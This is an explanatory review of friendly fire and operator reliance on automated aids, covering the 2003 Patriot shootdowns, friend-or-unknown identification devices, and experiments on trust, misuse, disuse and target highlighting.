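Central Command attributed the loss of the Tornado to a failure of its IFF transponder, which led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules and was not negligent.

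The British Board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. The problem went beyond this aircraft. According to an Army briefing described by Government Executive, electronic identification had low reliability, and transponders had jammed in earlier exercises because they received too many queries. If the aircraft had replied, or the criteria for classifying a target as a missile had been narrower, the crew would have had no misclassification to catch.

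But the British Board listed eight contributory factors, and only two of them, the missile criteria and the Tornado's transponder, were faults in the equipment. The others included the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the battery's isolation. This count doesn't measure how much each factor contributed, but it fits what the junior defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament, that no single cause was to blame.

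The procedures are also harder to defend because the equipment's weaknesses were known. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, so the Army had reason to expect that some friendly aircraft would not reply. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war, so even very rare failures could lead to a shootdown. Better IFF would reduce errors, but crews would still need a way to catch the rest.

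If the missile track was false, a faulty transponder is also a poor explanation for the loss of the F/A-18, because no aircraft would have been at the track's position to answer a query.

### Hawley on vigilance and training

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team spent several months reading the inquiries, interviewing staff and watching Patriot crews train.

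Hawley describes vigilance as a problem built into the operators' job. Automation had changed their role from controlling engagements to monitoring them, and attention is hard to sustain when nothing unusual happens for hours. When something does go wrong, operators have to rebuild their understanding of the airspace before they can judge whether to intervene, and by then they may have no time left to act.

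Hawley reports that operational tests had already revealed Patriot's tendency to misclassify tracks, but the information did not reach operator training. Crews practised set routines, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. He describes a culture that emphasised "trusting the system without question." According to the Army briefing, 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

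Hawley had warned about such failures in a 1992 paper, so his explanation is not simply hindsight. But his study reviewed two incidents and couldn't measure how much each factor contributed. Lapses of attention in particular don't explain the Tornado shootdown well, because the Patriot crew noticed the track, applied the criteria and fired within about a minute. They seem to have had no reason to doubt the symbol and no means of checking it.

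Hawley also blames automation bias, by which he means any unwarranted over-reliance on automation. It is uncertain whether the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado showed it in the stricter sense, because they had very little other evidence to weigh.

### What changed afterwards

After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that getting authorisation was often impractical against ballistic missiles, which leave too little time to ask. Patriot fired no more missiles in that war, and there were no more ballistic missiles for it to shoot at. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when Hawley wrote in 2017.

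*Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes Weapon Safe, a feature the Army later added to Patriot that requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. Making a launcher ready therefore no longer amounts to permission to fire, as it had under the standby rule. But operators can still consent without examining the track, and Hawley warns that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

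The Army also added similar incidents to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened the training, and crew members still moved on before they became fully proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when crews faced situations they had not practised.

The British reviewing commander recommended testing each aircraft's IFF after take-off and making the cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. Both measures should reduce the number of friendly aircraft that Patriot crews have to identify without an IFF reply.

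The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, but recognised that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system. Hawley agrees that operators who distrust the automation and intervene too much could be overwhelmed in such an attack. Crews therefore have to know when to switch between modes and what each mode will do. The officer directing the F/A-18 engagement apparently did not have this in mind.

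Little public evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows how air-defence crews now divide these decisions with their systems. US Patriot crews defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian missiles in June 2025. In his account of the attack, reported by the defence news site TWZ, General Dan Caine mentioned a small crew on duty and orders from higher headquarters to point the batteries north. The account doesn't establish which steps the crew left to the software.

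Air-defence crews still shoot down friendly aircraft. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment led to the error.

In March 2026, while Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15Es. All six crew members survived. The Defense Science Board had warned in 2005 that future air-defence crews would have to defend against missiles and aircraft at once. Britzky, Regan and colleagues (2026) reported in *Three US fighter jets accidentally shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses* that Central Command was still investigating the cause, so the incident can't yet be attributed to the crews, their equipment or poor coordination.

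## Combat identification devices that answer "friend" or "unknown"

When a British Tornado did not reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query in 2003, the computer in the Patriot air defense system treated the missing reply as one sign that the aircraft was a missile. Armies have also developed query-and-reply devices for tanks and rifles. These devices can confirm that a target is friendly but not that it is hostile, so the shooter has to decide what a missing reply means.

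### How the devices work

Friendly fire killed 35 Americans and wounded 72 in the 1991 Gulf War (Kogler, 2003, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*). The US Army then began work on the Battlefield Combat Identification System for ground vehicles. When a gunner points the laser rangefinder at a target, the system sends an encrypted query. A friendly target with a working transponder sends back a coded reply, and the system reports "friend". If no valid reply comes back, the gunner hears "unknown". A version for foot soldiers combined a laser on the rifle with a radio transponder on the helmet.

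A missing reply can have many causes. Enemies, civilians and allies with different equipment do not carry the transponder. A friendly soldier's battery may be flat or the antenna broken. Bryant and Smith (2011) point out in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* that hills and dust can also block the signal, and they warn that users may misinterpret a negative answer because it is ambiguous.

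Shooters can easily take "unknown" to mean "enemy", because the device gives two answers and they have two choices, to fire or to hold fire. The display can encourage this. In Bryant and Smith's simulated device, a light turned blue for a friend and stayed dark for anyone else, so an enemy would look the same as a friend whose battery was flat. Experience can also encourage it, because in some settings nearly every "unknown" is an enemy.

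### The same answer in a different context

Suppose there are 50 hostile vehicles in an area and 50 friendly ones with transponders, of which 49 reply when queried. The device answers "unknown" for 51 vehicles, and 50 of them (98%) are hostile. Then 50 allied vehicles without transponders arrive. The device works as before, but it now answers "unknown" for 101 vehicles, of which only 50 (about 50%) are hostile.

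In general, the share of "unknown" answers that refer to enemies is

*H* / (*H* + *S* + *N*),

where *H* is the number of hostile vehicles, *S* the number of equipped friends that fail to reply, and *N* the number of allies and civilians without transponders. Better hardware can reduce only *S*, which is already down to 1 in this example. The answer "friend" is right all 49 times both before and after the allies arrive, provided that no enemy can fake a reply.

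The table shows what this means for a gunner who fires at every "unknown" and for one who looks first and fires only at vehicles that also appear hostile. It assumes that the second gunner recognises 80% of enemies and mistakes 20% of friends for enemies.

| | Fire at every "unknown" | Look first |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the allies arrive** | 50 enemies and 1 friend hit | 40 enemies and probably no friends hit |
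| **After the allies arrive** | 50 enemies and 51 friends hit | 40 enemies and about 10 friends hit |

Looking before firing lets 10 enemies go both before and after the unequipped allies arrive, but it saves about one friend before they arrive and about 41 afterwards. If a gunner keeps firing on "unknown" without looking and hits an ally, this is usually an interaction failure. The device correctly answered "unknown", and the gunner might have held fire on that answer if told that unequipped allies had arrived.

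### A live-fire test with an unreliable device

Kogler tested a simulated device with live ammunition at a US Army range in Maryland. He wanted more realistic conditions than those of a laboratory study by Dzindolet and colleagues, where students looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs. Twelve military police fired at pop-up targets 75 to 200 metres away. Each target stayed up for three or four seconds or until hit. Each scenario had five friendly targets in standard US camouflage and ten threats in a tiger-stripe pattern. The soldiers pressed a switch on the rifle to query a target and heard the answer through a headset.

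Each soldier completed nine scenarios, one for each combination of three pairs of goggles and three device conditions. The goggles let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light, and the darkest pair approximated dusk. The soldiers had no device, a "100% reliable" device that confirmed every friend, or a "60% reliable" device that confirmed three of the five friends and answered "unknown" for the other two. Kogler told them the reliability before each scenario. The table adds up his results for individual soldiers.

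| Light through goggles | Friends shot, no device | Friends shot, 60% reliable | Friends shot, 100% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 of 60 | 9 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 10% | 22 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 2% | 41 of 60 | 17 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| **All goggles** | **83 of 180** | **38 of 180** | **0 of 180** |

The device reduced friendly fire without making soldiers miss more enemies. They missed about 13% of enemies without it, 12% with the 60% version and 9% with the 100% version, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The device didn't slow them down either. On average, they first fired at an enemy after 3.3 seconds with it and 3.4 seconds without it.

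The 100% version had a perfect score because the scenarios included no civilians or unequipped allies, so "unknown" always meant a threat. Kogler cites an estimate that the real hardware was nearly 99% reliable, but he expected a lower figure in the field because some friendly troops would have damaged transponders or none at all.

Kogler argues that soldiers misused the 60% version of the device when they could hardly see. The soldiers reported that vision accounted for a little over half of their decision with the clearest goggles but less than a fifth with the darkest. He concludes that they shot when the device wrongly answered "unknown" for a friend.

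The counts support a simpler explanation, that friends who got an "unknown" answer were about as likely to be shot as they were with no device, while friends whom the device confirmed were safe. When soldiers wore the darkest goggles, the 60% version answered "unknown" for 24 friends, and soldiers seem to have shot 17 of them, or 71%. With no device, they shot 68% of friends. This calculation assumes that soldiers never shot a confirmed friend, which fits the data because nobody shot more than two friends in a scenario with the 60% version.

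Shooting at an "unknown" was also a reasonable choice, because 10 of the 12 targets per scenario that the 60% version labeled "unknown" (83%) were threats. Kogler told the soldiers what share of friends the device would confirm, which is different from the chance that an "unknown" is hostile. A soldier who confused the two would have underestimated how likely an "unknown" was to be a threat.

### Telling users what "unknown" is worth

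Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether people use a combat identification device better when they know how reliable its "unknown" answer is. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises their work as part of a Canadian defence research project. Participants had difficulty estimating the reliability themselves. Those who believed the device was more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more. When the researchers disclosed the true reliability, trust and reliance became more appropriate.

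The researchers judged whether reliance was appropriate by comparing each person's response criterion with the best possible one, which depends on how many targets are hostile and how bad each kind of error is. In the example with the vehicles, suppose hitting a friend is as bad as letting an enemy go. Before the allies arrive, a gunner who hears "unknown" should fire unless the target's appearance is more than 50 times as typical of a friend as of an enemy. After they arrive, the gunner should fire only if the target's appearance is at least as typical of an enemy as of a friend. If hitting a friend is ten times as bad as letting an enemy go, the evidence for an enemy has to be ten times as strong in both cases.

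This kind of disclosure changes the criterion, so unless it also leads people to look more carefully, it can reduce friendly fire only if more enemies are missed. That trade-off may be worthwhile, as in the second row of the vehicle table. Its size is unclear because Bryant's summary does not report how many friends or enemies participants shot.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson followed this up by comparing ways of displaying the reliability. One display used a graphic that degraded as reliability fell, and another showed reliability as a proportion. They also tested whether to combine the reliability with the friend-or-unknown answer or show the two separately. Bryant reports that the degrading graphic made people better at telling friends from enemies, and that combining the reliability with the answer led people to rely on the device more appropriately. He gives no sample size or error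 rates for this experiment either, so it supports showing the reliability with the answer but can't be used to estimate how many lives that would save.

Disclosing the reliability of "unknown" is also harder in the field, where it depends on who else is present. The researchers knew the true figure because they had set it. If commanders in the vehicle example know only that 10 to 50 unequipped allies are in the area, "unknown" could mean hostile in anywhere from 82% to 50% of cases. A precise figure on the display would then be misleading, and it could go out of date even if the device worked correctly.

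### Querying a target or tracking friendly positions

Armies can also try to reduce friendly fire with blue-force tracking, which collects the positions of friendly units over a network and shows them to soldiers on a map. It doesn't need a line of sight to the target, but it works only if the network is working and the positions are current.

Bryant and Smith used a modified computer game to compare two aids, a query device on the rifle and a handheld map of friendly positions. Twenty-four volunteers, recruited from a defence laboratory and local universities, guarded a checkpoint and had to shoot enemies but not friends. Each person did this with each aid and without one. Both aids raised the share of enemies that people shot and lowered the share of friends they shot, and neither aid was significantly better. Sensitivity therefore improved, but under ideal conditions, since every friend's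 equipment worked and the map was up to date.

In a second experiment, another 24 people used the map with and without a ten-second delay. They still shot more than 90% of enemies in every condition, but the delay sharply increased the number of friends they shot. Warning them about the delay made no significant difference. Bryant and Smith note that real tracking systems typically lag by several minutes, so ten seconds is a mild test.

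This result limits the case for disclosure. Participants knew that the dots were ten seconds old, but not where each friend had gone since. A friend who had walked away from his dot could look like an enemy, much as a friend with a flat battery does to someone using a query device. Participants could still have responded to the warning by holding fire more often, but they did not. This may be because they had already used the accurate map and then the delayed map without a warning, and had formed a habit before they heard about the delay.

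### What shooters do with uncertain cues

When "unknown" could mean either friend or enemy, the shooter must judge by the target's appearance and behaviour. *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (Bryant and Smith, 2009) used the same game to study what happens when these cues are unreliable. Participants saw ten blocks of 20 figures, half of them friends. Uniform, rifle, direction of movement and pauses distinguished the two sides. In the eight middle blocks, two figures from one side had one characteristic of the other side, such as an enemy in Canadian camouflage.

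Participants shot 15% to 25% of friends on average, and this did not change significantly when the cues became unreliable. They continued to shoot more than 80% of enemies, but the rate was lower when some enemies wore Canadian camouflage or carried a Canadian rifle than in the final block, where all the cues were reliable again. Misleading appearances therefore seem to have led to missed enemies more than to friendly fire. The evidence is weak, because the same blocks did not differ significantly from the first one, which also had reliable cues. The report gives a sample of 30, but its statistics correspond to 24.

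Bryant's project summary, published four months before the full report, stated that people in this experiment shot more friends when some friends had an enemy characteristic. The full report found no significant increase, so the experiment is weak evidence that uncertain cues cause friendly fire.

Threat warnings may matter more. In another experiment that Bryant describes, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village after reading a briefing that did or did not mention a general threat. Those warned of a threat were slightly more likely to identify a friendly or neutral person as hostile, though the effect was marginal, and they were not significantly better at identifying real enemies. A warning could similarly make a soldier with a query device more willing to fire at an "unknown".

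### From simulated shooting to combat

The rates of friendly fire in these experiments probably depended on the instructions participants received, so they are weak evidence of the rates in combat. In pilot studies for the Canadian experiments, participants worried so much about shooting friends that they became overly cautious. Bryant and Smith therefore told later participants that the enemy was planning to attack an orphanage and that they had to stop every enemy as quickly as possible.

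Comparisons between conditions are more informative because the same people worked under the same instructions with and without an aid. Confirmed friends are plausibly safer outside the laboratory too, and Kogler found the same effect with soldiers firing live rounds. But the size of the benefit depends on how well soldiers can identify a target without the device and on how many friends carry working transponders, which the experimenters chose.

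The tasks also left out much of what makes identification hard in combat. In both of Bryant and Smith's studies, the shooter was stationary and figures appeared one at a time, each either a friend or an enemy. Kogler's soldiers were in no danger from the targets. None of the three studies had civilians in view or a commander on the radio. Fear and confusion might lead soldiers to rely on the device more, or to fire without using it at all, and these experiments cannot show which is more likely.

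The Canadian researchers planned to use a field exercise to test their account of how soldiers make identification decisions, but they cancelled the test because they could not find one that allowed enough experimental control. Bryant considered a coalition exercise in Florida in July 2008, but it offered no direct way to measure the relevant human performance. The forward air controllers, who make key identification decisions, provided no data because they were helping to run the exercise.

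## Camouflaged soldiers in photographs: the same aid shown before or after the judgment

The laboratory study that Kogler wanted to make more realistic was one of a series in which students searched photographs for camouflaged soldiers. The aid in these experiments gave a definite answer each time, "present" or "absent", unlike a friend-or-unknown device. Students who saw this answer before making their own judgment repeated about a quarter of the aid's errors. Most of those who saw it only afterwards then refused to rely on the aid, even though it had done better than they had.

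### The contrast detector

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes both versions of the experiment. College students looked at about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, each for about three quarters of a second. About half the slides contained one soldier, sometimes easy to see and sometimes well camouflaged. The researchers told the students that a computer routine, the contrast detector, had scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a human being.

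In the first version, the detector's answer appeared after the slide, as the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. The students then said whether they thought there was a soldier, taking as long as they liked, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. They knew that the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on their group. The instructions described the two kinds of error as equally serious.

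*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, the journal article on this version, reports on 91 students, some of whom worked without the detector. Those who had it erred 27% of the time when it was wrong, which the researchers treated as a measure of misuse, and 13% of the time when it was right, which they treated as a measure of disuse. They concluded that misuse was more common, regardless of how reliable the detector was.

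Both figures are estimates rather than simple counts of wrong answers. The researchers used signal detection theory to work out how well the students separated slides with a soldier from slides without one. They took the shortfall from perfect separation as the error rate. (In technical terms, this is one minus the area under the curve that plots hits against false alarms as the response criterion changes.)

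### Why the misuse figure is misleading

The researchers' measure of misuse covers every error a person makes when the aid is wrong, including those that come from a sensible policy. For example, a student who always agreed with the 90% accurate detector would err on every slide where it erred, so her misuse score would be 100%, but she would be wrong on only 10% of all slides. If she would be wrong on 20% without help, copying the detector would halve her errors.

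The student can do better still by overruling the detector when she has seen the slide clearly. Robinson and Sorkin's contingent criterion model (1985) describes how a person can combine the detector's answer with what they saw. The person requires less evidence to report a target after the detector reports one, and more after it reports none. If half the slides contain a soldier and the detector is right 90% of the time on both kinds, the odds of a soldier are nine to one when it answers "present". The student should then answer "absent" only if what she saw is more than nine times as likely with an empty slide as with one containing a soldier. With the 60% detector, the threshold is only 1.5 times.

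The table applies this strategy to an imaginary student who is right 80% of the time on her own and whose errors are independent of the detector's. It also shows how many errors a student would make if she always copied the detector, and how many if she erred at the rates found in the experiment (27% when the detector is wrong and 13% when it is right).

| Detector's accuracy | Errors, always copying | Errors, experiment's rates | Errors, best strategy | Share of detector's errors repeated, best strategy |
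|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 19% | 19% | 27% |
| 75% | 25% | 17% | 16% | 43% |
| 90% | 10% | 14% | 8% | 68% |

A student using the best strategy would still repeat about two thirds of the 90% detector's errors, so a high misuse score can come from using a good aid well. At the rates found in the experiment, a student with that detector would make more errors than one who always copied it. This suggests that students with the best detector relied on it too little, which is disuse.

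The comparison is rough, because 27% and 13% are pooled across the three groups and come from a different way of calculating errors. The best strategy also depends on how accurate the student is without help. Repeating only 27% of the 90% detector's errors would be ideal for someone who is right about 92% of the time alone. But the students erred 13% of the time even when the detector gave them the right answer, so they were probably less accurate than that.

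The students erred more often when the detector was wrong than when it was right, so it must have influenced them, unless its errors happened to fall on harder slides. They did not copy it blindly, since they were usually right when it was wrong. Dzindolet and colleagues inferred that the detector's reliability made no difference to the students' bias towards it. They noted that the students received the reliability figure early on, and that feedback after every slide might have had more effect. Disclosing the aid's reliability did help in the later study by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands.

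Later researchers used better benchmarks. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley compared people who had a 93% reliable aid with seven statistical models of joint decisions. They wanted to explain why operators often do worse than they would if they combined their own evidence with the aid's optimally. One explanation is that people adjust their criterion in the right direction after getting the aid's answer, but not far enough.

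Another approach is to compare decisions made with and without the aid. *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* had 24 participants each make 2,400 decisions about whether aircraft would pass too close to each other, either alone or with a 90% reliable aid. Wrong advice does harm to the extent that it causes errors people would not have made alone. In the paper's model, people can benefit from advice without simply adopting it, by holding back the answer that the advice contradicts.

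### Refusing a better aid

In the second version of the soldier experiment, students recorded their answer and their confidence before they saw the detector's answer, so it could not affect their judgment of that slide. After 200 slides, the researchers told some of them how many errors they and the detector had made. The students then chose whether to use their own answers or the detector's to earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten random slides.

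Most students chose their own decisions over the aid's. Dzindolet and colleagues report that 67% did so in a 1999 study by Moes and colleagues, even after learning that the aid had made half as many errors as they had. In Dzindolet and colleagues' own experiments, the figure was 81% among students who learned that the aid was far superior.

These choices fit the definition of disuse better than the first experiment's figures fit misuse, because the students knew how accurate they and the detector had been and still chose their own, less accurate answers. But the choice cost them little, since a student who is right 80% of the time would earn an average of $4.00 from ten slides, compared with $4.50 for a detector that is right 90% of the time. Some students may have been willing to give up 50 cents to have their own work count. An operator deciding whether to fire has more at stake, although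 that could also make the operator less willing to leave the decision to a machine.

### Was the order responsible?

The researchers attributed the difference between the two versions to automation bias, which could affect the students' judgments only when the detector's answer came first. Dzindolet and colleagues called this evidence indirect because it comes from comparing separate studies.

Besides the order, the versions differed in how students could use the detector's answer. Students who saw it first decided slide by slide and could combine it with what they had seen, while those who saw it last had to make a single choice between themselves and the detector. The researchers measured errors in the first version and a preference in the second. If students with the 90% detector were already relying on it too little when its answer came first, the results of the two versions conflict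 less than they appear to.

A direct test would give every participant the final decision on each slide and show them all the same detector answers. Half would see the detector's answer immediately, and half only after giving a provisional answer of their own. Any difference in final errors between the groups would be due to the order. If one order prevented errors that occurred under the other, those errors would be interaction failures.

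Asking for a provisional answer also shows whether wrong advice overturned a correct judgment. But it takes extra time, and people who have committed to an answer may be less willing to change it. The soldier experiments can't show how strong that reluctance is, because students in the second version couldn't revise their answers.

### How distrust grows

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three further studies with the same kind of slides. Participants at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids.

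High expectations of machines may be part of the reason. In related work by the same group, students expected a machine to make about 14 errors in 200 slides and a person to make about 46. A detector that is right 90% of the time makes 20 errors in 200, so it would disappoint them even though it makes fewer than half the errors they expected from a person.

Some of the detector's errors are also much easier to notice than its successes. If the detector answers "absent" when a soldier is in plain view, the student knows at once that it is wrong and may doubt that it can find a hidden one. But when it correctly reports a soldier the student missed, the slide looks empty to the student, who may take the answer for a false alarm.

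This can make a good aid look much worse than it is. Suppose again that the student is right 80% of the time, the detector is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 52 of 200 slides, and the detector will be right on 36 of them. A student who blames the detector for every disagreement will think it made 52 errors when it made 20.

Trust may fall even when people can recognise the aid's successes. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people memorised images and tried to pick out the one they had seen from a pair. On each of 40 trials, they answered alone, received the aid's recommendation and gave a final answer. The aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. If one failure lowered trust as much as ten successes raised it, for example, trust in a 90% accurate aid would decline over time, because the aid succeeds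 only nine times for each failure.

Most students in the coupon experiments rejected the detector even when they knew the error counts, so misjudging its record can't fully explain their choices. In one of these experiments, 23% of participants justified their refusal by saying that they trusted the detector less than they trusted themselves. People can have fairly high trust in the detector and still trust themselves more. They can also continue to do so after feedback if they believe that they will improve or that their errors were bad luck.

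Pride may also lead people to reject an aid. Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, proposed that people become less willing to use automation as they invest more in their own unaided performance. They called this the John Henry effect, after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. An intent error is choosing one option while knowing that another is more likely to succeed. Cornelius (2025), in *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions*, studied such errors in simulated firing decisions with an aid that never made a mistake, so anyone who rejected it couldn't have been reacting to its past performance errors.

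Distrust also doesn't always change what people do. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments by Lee and Moray in which participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could control each of its three subsystems manually or automatically. One subsystem failed from time to time, but participants rarely changed how they controlled it during a session, even after a failure. Some tended to use manual control throughout, and others tended to use the automation. In *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on trust, Lee and See (2004) concluded that trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it.

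There is less evidence from trained operators. In one experiment, 22 operators of unmanned aircraft worked with either a high- or low-reliability version of a hypothetical target identification system. Reliability affected their trust less than the researchers had expected, and the effect seemed to depend on how tired the operators were. Military crews may therefore not lose trust as steeply as students did.

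### Explaining the detector's errors

In the 2003 studies, Dzindolet and colleagues also tested a remedy, which was to tell participants why the aid might err. Participants then trusted and relied on the aid more, even when it did not deserve the trust.

An explanation can make an error seem less alarming. A student who knows that the detector looks for contrasts can attribute a missed soldier in plain view to a uniform that happened to match the background, rather than suspect that the whole system is broken. But the same explanation applies equally to a detector that errs on 10% of slides and one that errs on 40%, so it can raise trust in both.

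An explanation can calibrate trust only if it helps the user predict when the aid will fail. Telling students that the detector misses soldiers whose uniforms match the background is useful if they can check the background and look harder where uniforms would blend in. Students would also need the error rate, ideally for each kind of terrain. The coupon experiments show that an error rate alone may not be enough.

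### Do false alarms do more damage than misses?

According to *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System* (Knocton, 2020), developers of ATR systems typically choose a low threshold to reduce the risk of missing a target. The resulting false alarms tend to reduce operators' trust in and reliance on the system.

A low alarm threshold defeats its purpose if operators stop responding to alarms, because they then ignore the genuine ones too. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect. In a 1995 study, Bliss and colleagues reduced it by publicising how trustworthy the alarm was. Sorkin and Woods showed mathematically in 1985 that the best threshold for an aid working alone is not always the best for the aid and operator together.

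False alarms seem likely to damage trust more than misses because the operator has to attend to each one and can check it, whereas a miss goes unnoticed unless the operator finds the target some other way. A 2023 Canadian experiment tested this idea with 50 people from a psychology student pool, who searched sonar images of the seabed for mines, a task where industry has reported widespread disuse of ATR.

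On each of 340 trials, participants gave a first impression, saw advice from an ATR aid and a supposedly human "co-commander" whose advice was programmed, and then gave a final answer. For one group, the aid raised false alarms on 25% of trials and missed mines on 5.6%. For the other group, these rates were reversed. Both aids therefore made errors on about 31% of trials, and the co-commander made errors on 27%.

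Trust in the aid fell during the experiment in both groups, and the type of error made no significant difference. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The effect may also have been small, because participants received no feedback during the main trials and sonar images are hard to read, so they often couldn't tell a false alarm from a mine they had overlooked. The researchers had also told them that the aid compared objects with a database of known mine characteristics. This may have worked like the explanations in the 2003 studies, by giving participants an innocent reason for the aid's mistakes.

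The type of error did affect how participants saw themselves and the co-commander. Those whose aid raised few false alarms but missed many mines became more confident in their own ability, while the others did not. They also trusted the co-commander more, though this only just reached statistical significance. The researchers suggest that these participants took credit for finding mines the aid had missed. If people compare the aid with themselves when deciding whom to follow, an aid that misses many targets could lose influence even though trust in it falls no faster than trust in one that raises many false alarms.

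The co-commander complicates the comparison with the soldier experiments. When two advisers disagree about whether a mine is present, one of them always supports the participant's first impression, which gives the participant a two-to-one majority and an easy reason to ignore the other adviser. The reported results cover trust and confidence, but the researchers left the data on whether participants followed the aid for a separate publication.

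The task's rewards also affect what people respond to. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton found that participants attended only to how often the automation raised alarms. They attributed this to a simple reward structure with no explicit penalty for trusting the automation. In target recognition, checking an alarm takes time and believing a false one can kill someone, so experiments that leave out these consequences may be poor guides to how operators will respond.

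## Highlighting targets in the operator's view

The contrast detector in the photograph experiments showed students whether a soldier was present, but not where. Many target recognition displays also show the location, with a box around the object, an arrow pointing to it or a soft glow around its outline. These marks help operators find the target faster, but they can also cause attentional tunnelling, in which operators focus so closely on what is marked that they miss what is not. Tunnelling differs from automation bias, which can lead an operator to accept a mark on the wrong object.

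### How a mark speeds up search

Someone looking for one object among many similar ones has to inspect them one by one, and on average finds it about halfway through. Warden, Wickens and colleagues, in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, give the average search time as

*a* + *nT*/2,

where *n* is the number of other objects, *T* the time it takes to inspect and dismiss one of them, and *a* the time it takes to confirm the target and respond. A perfect mark reduces this to *a* + *T*, because the person has only one object to inspect. From an earlier experiment, the researchers estimated *T* at 0.33 seconds and *a* at 4.6 seconds. With 30 other objects, a search would then take about 9.6 seconds without a mark and 4.9 seconds with one. Nearly all of the remaining time goes into confirming the target and responding, so a hurried operator can save much more only by checking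 less.

The benefit also depends on how directly the mark shows where the object is. A headset can keep an arrow pointing at the object as the wearer's head turns. A map shows the object's position from above, so the wearer has to work out where that is in the scene ahead.

### Early experiments with helmet displays

Much of the research on tunnelling goes back to work for the US Army in the late 1990s, including Yeh, Wickens and Seagull's technical report on helmet-mounted displays, *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (1998). Yeh's dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), found that marks helped people detect targets they expected but drew attention away from unexpected ones. The size of this effect depended on how reliable the marks were.

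Warden and colleagues describe another early experiment, in which soldiers received an 85% reliable cue either on a handheld display or as an arrow in a headset. The arrow helped more than the handheld cue when it was right, but did more harm when it pointed to something that was not a target. Headset cues also made people less likely to detect unmarked threats, even high-priority ones.

### An arrow that points to the wrong object

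In a 2023 experiment, Warden and colleagues tested whether the most helpful cue is also the most harmful when it is wrong. They placed 48 objects made of toy blocks around a room and had 56 psychology students wear a HoloLens 2, a commercial headset that overlays images on the real world. Before each trial, a student studied a picture of one object for five seconds, then searched for it with no help, with an arrow, with a small map that marked its position, or with its picture still in view.

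For half the students, each aid was wrong on two of its 12 trials. On those trials, the object was not in the room, and the arrow or map indicated a similar one instead. The correct response was to report the object absent.

| Aid | Correct answers on normal trials | Correct answers on faulty trials |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
| Picture | 80% | 43% |

In one place the paper also gives 57% for the picture on faulty trials, but 43% fits better with the error rate of about 60% that it uses later. Students with the map did about as badly on faulty trials as those with the arrow. With no aid, students were right about 65% of the time.

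Students were still slightly more accurate overall with the arrow, answering about 76% correctly compared with 74% with the picture. They were also much faster with the arrow, while the picture made them slower than having no aid. If the rates in the table stayed the same at other levels of reliability, students would be more accurate with the arrow than with the picture as long as the arrow was right more than about 77% of the time. But this calculation treats all errors as equally bad, and an army might prefer the slower aid if following a wrong arrow could mean firing on a civilian vehicle.

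Warden and colleagues attribute most of the errors students made when the arrow was wrong to automation bias. Memory may also have contributed. The picture still showed the correct object on faulty trials, so students could compare it with the lookalike, while those with the arrow had to remember what they had seen. Students also took longer when the arrow was wrong, which suggests that they sometimes noticed a problem.

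Showing the arrow and the picture together would help distinguish between the two explanations. If students then rejected more of the lookalikes, the errors they avoided would have been interaction failures.

### Boxes and soft highlights in an Army simulation

Designers have tried to prevent tunnelling by making marks less conspicuous. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022) reports a US Army test of this idea with 41 active-duty soldiers and analyses data from 40 of them. The soldiers guarded a checkpoint in virtual reality. On each trial, a uniformed figure walked towards them among civilians, and they had to decide from its camouflage pattern whether it was a friend or an enemy. They also had to report a civilian who appeared in a nearby window.

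Each soldier completed 24 trials with a yellow box around the approaching figure, 24 with a soft yellow glow and 24 with no mark. To imitate an imperfect aid, the software also marked about a third of the civilians in the street.

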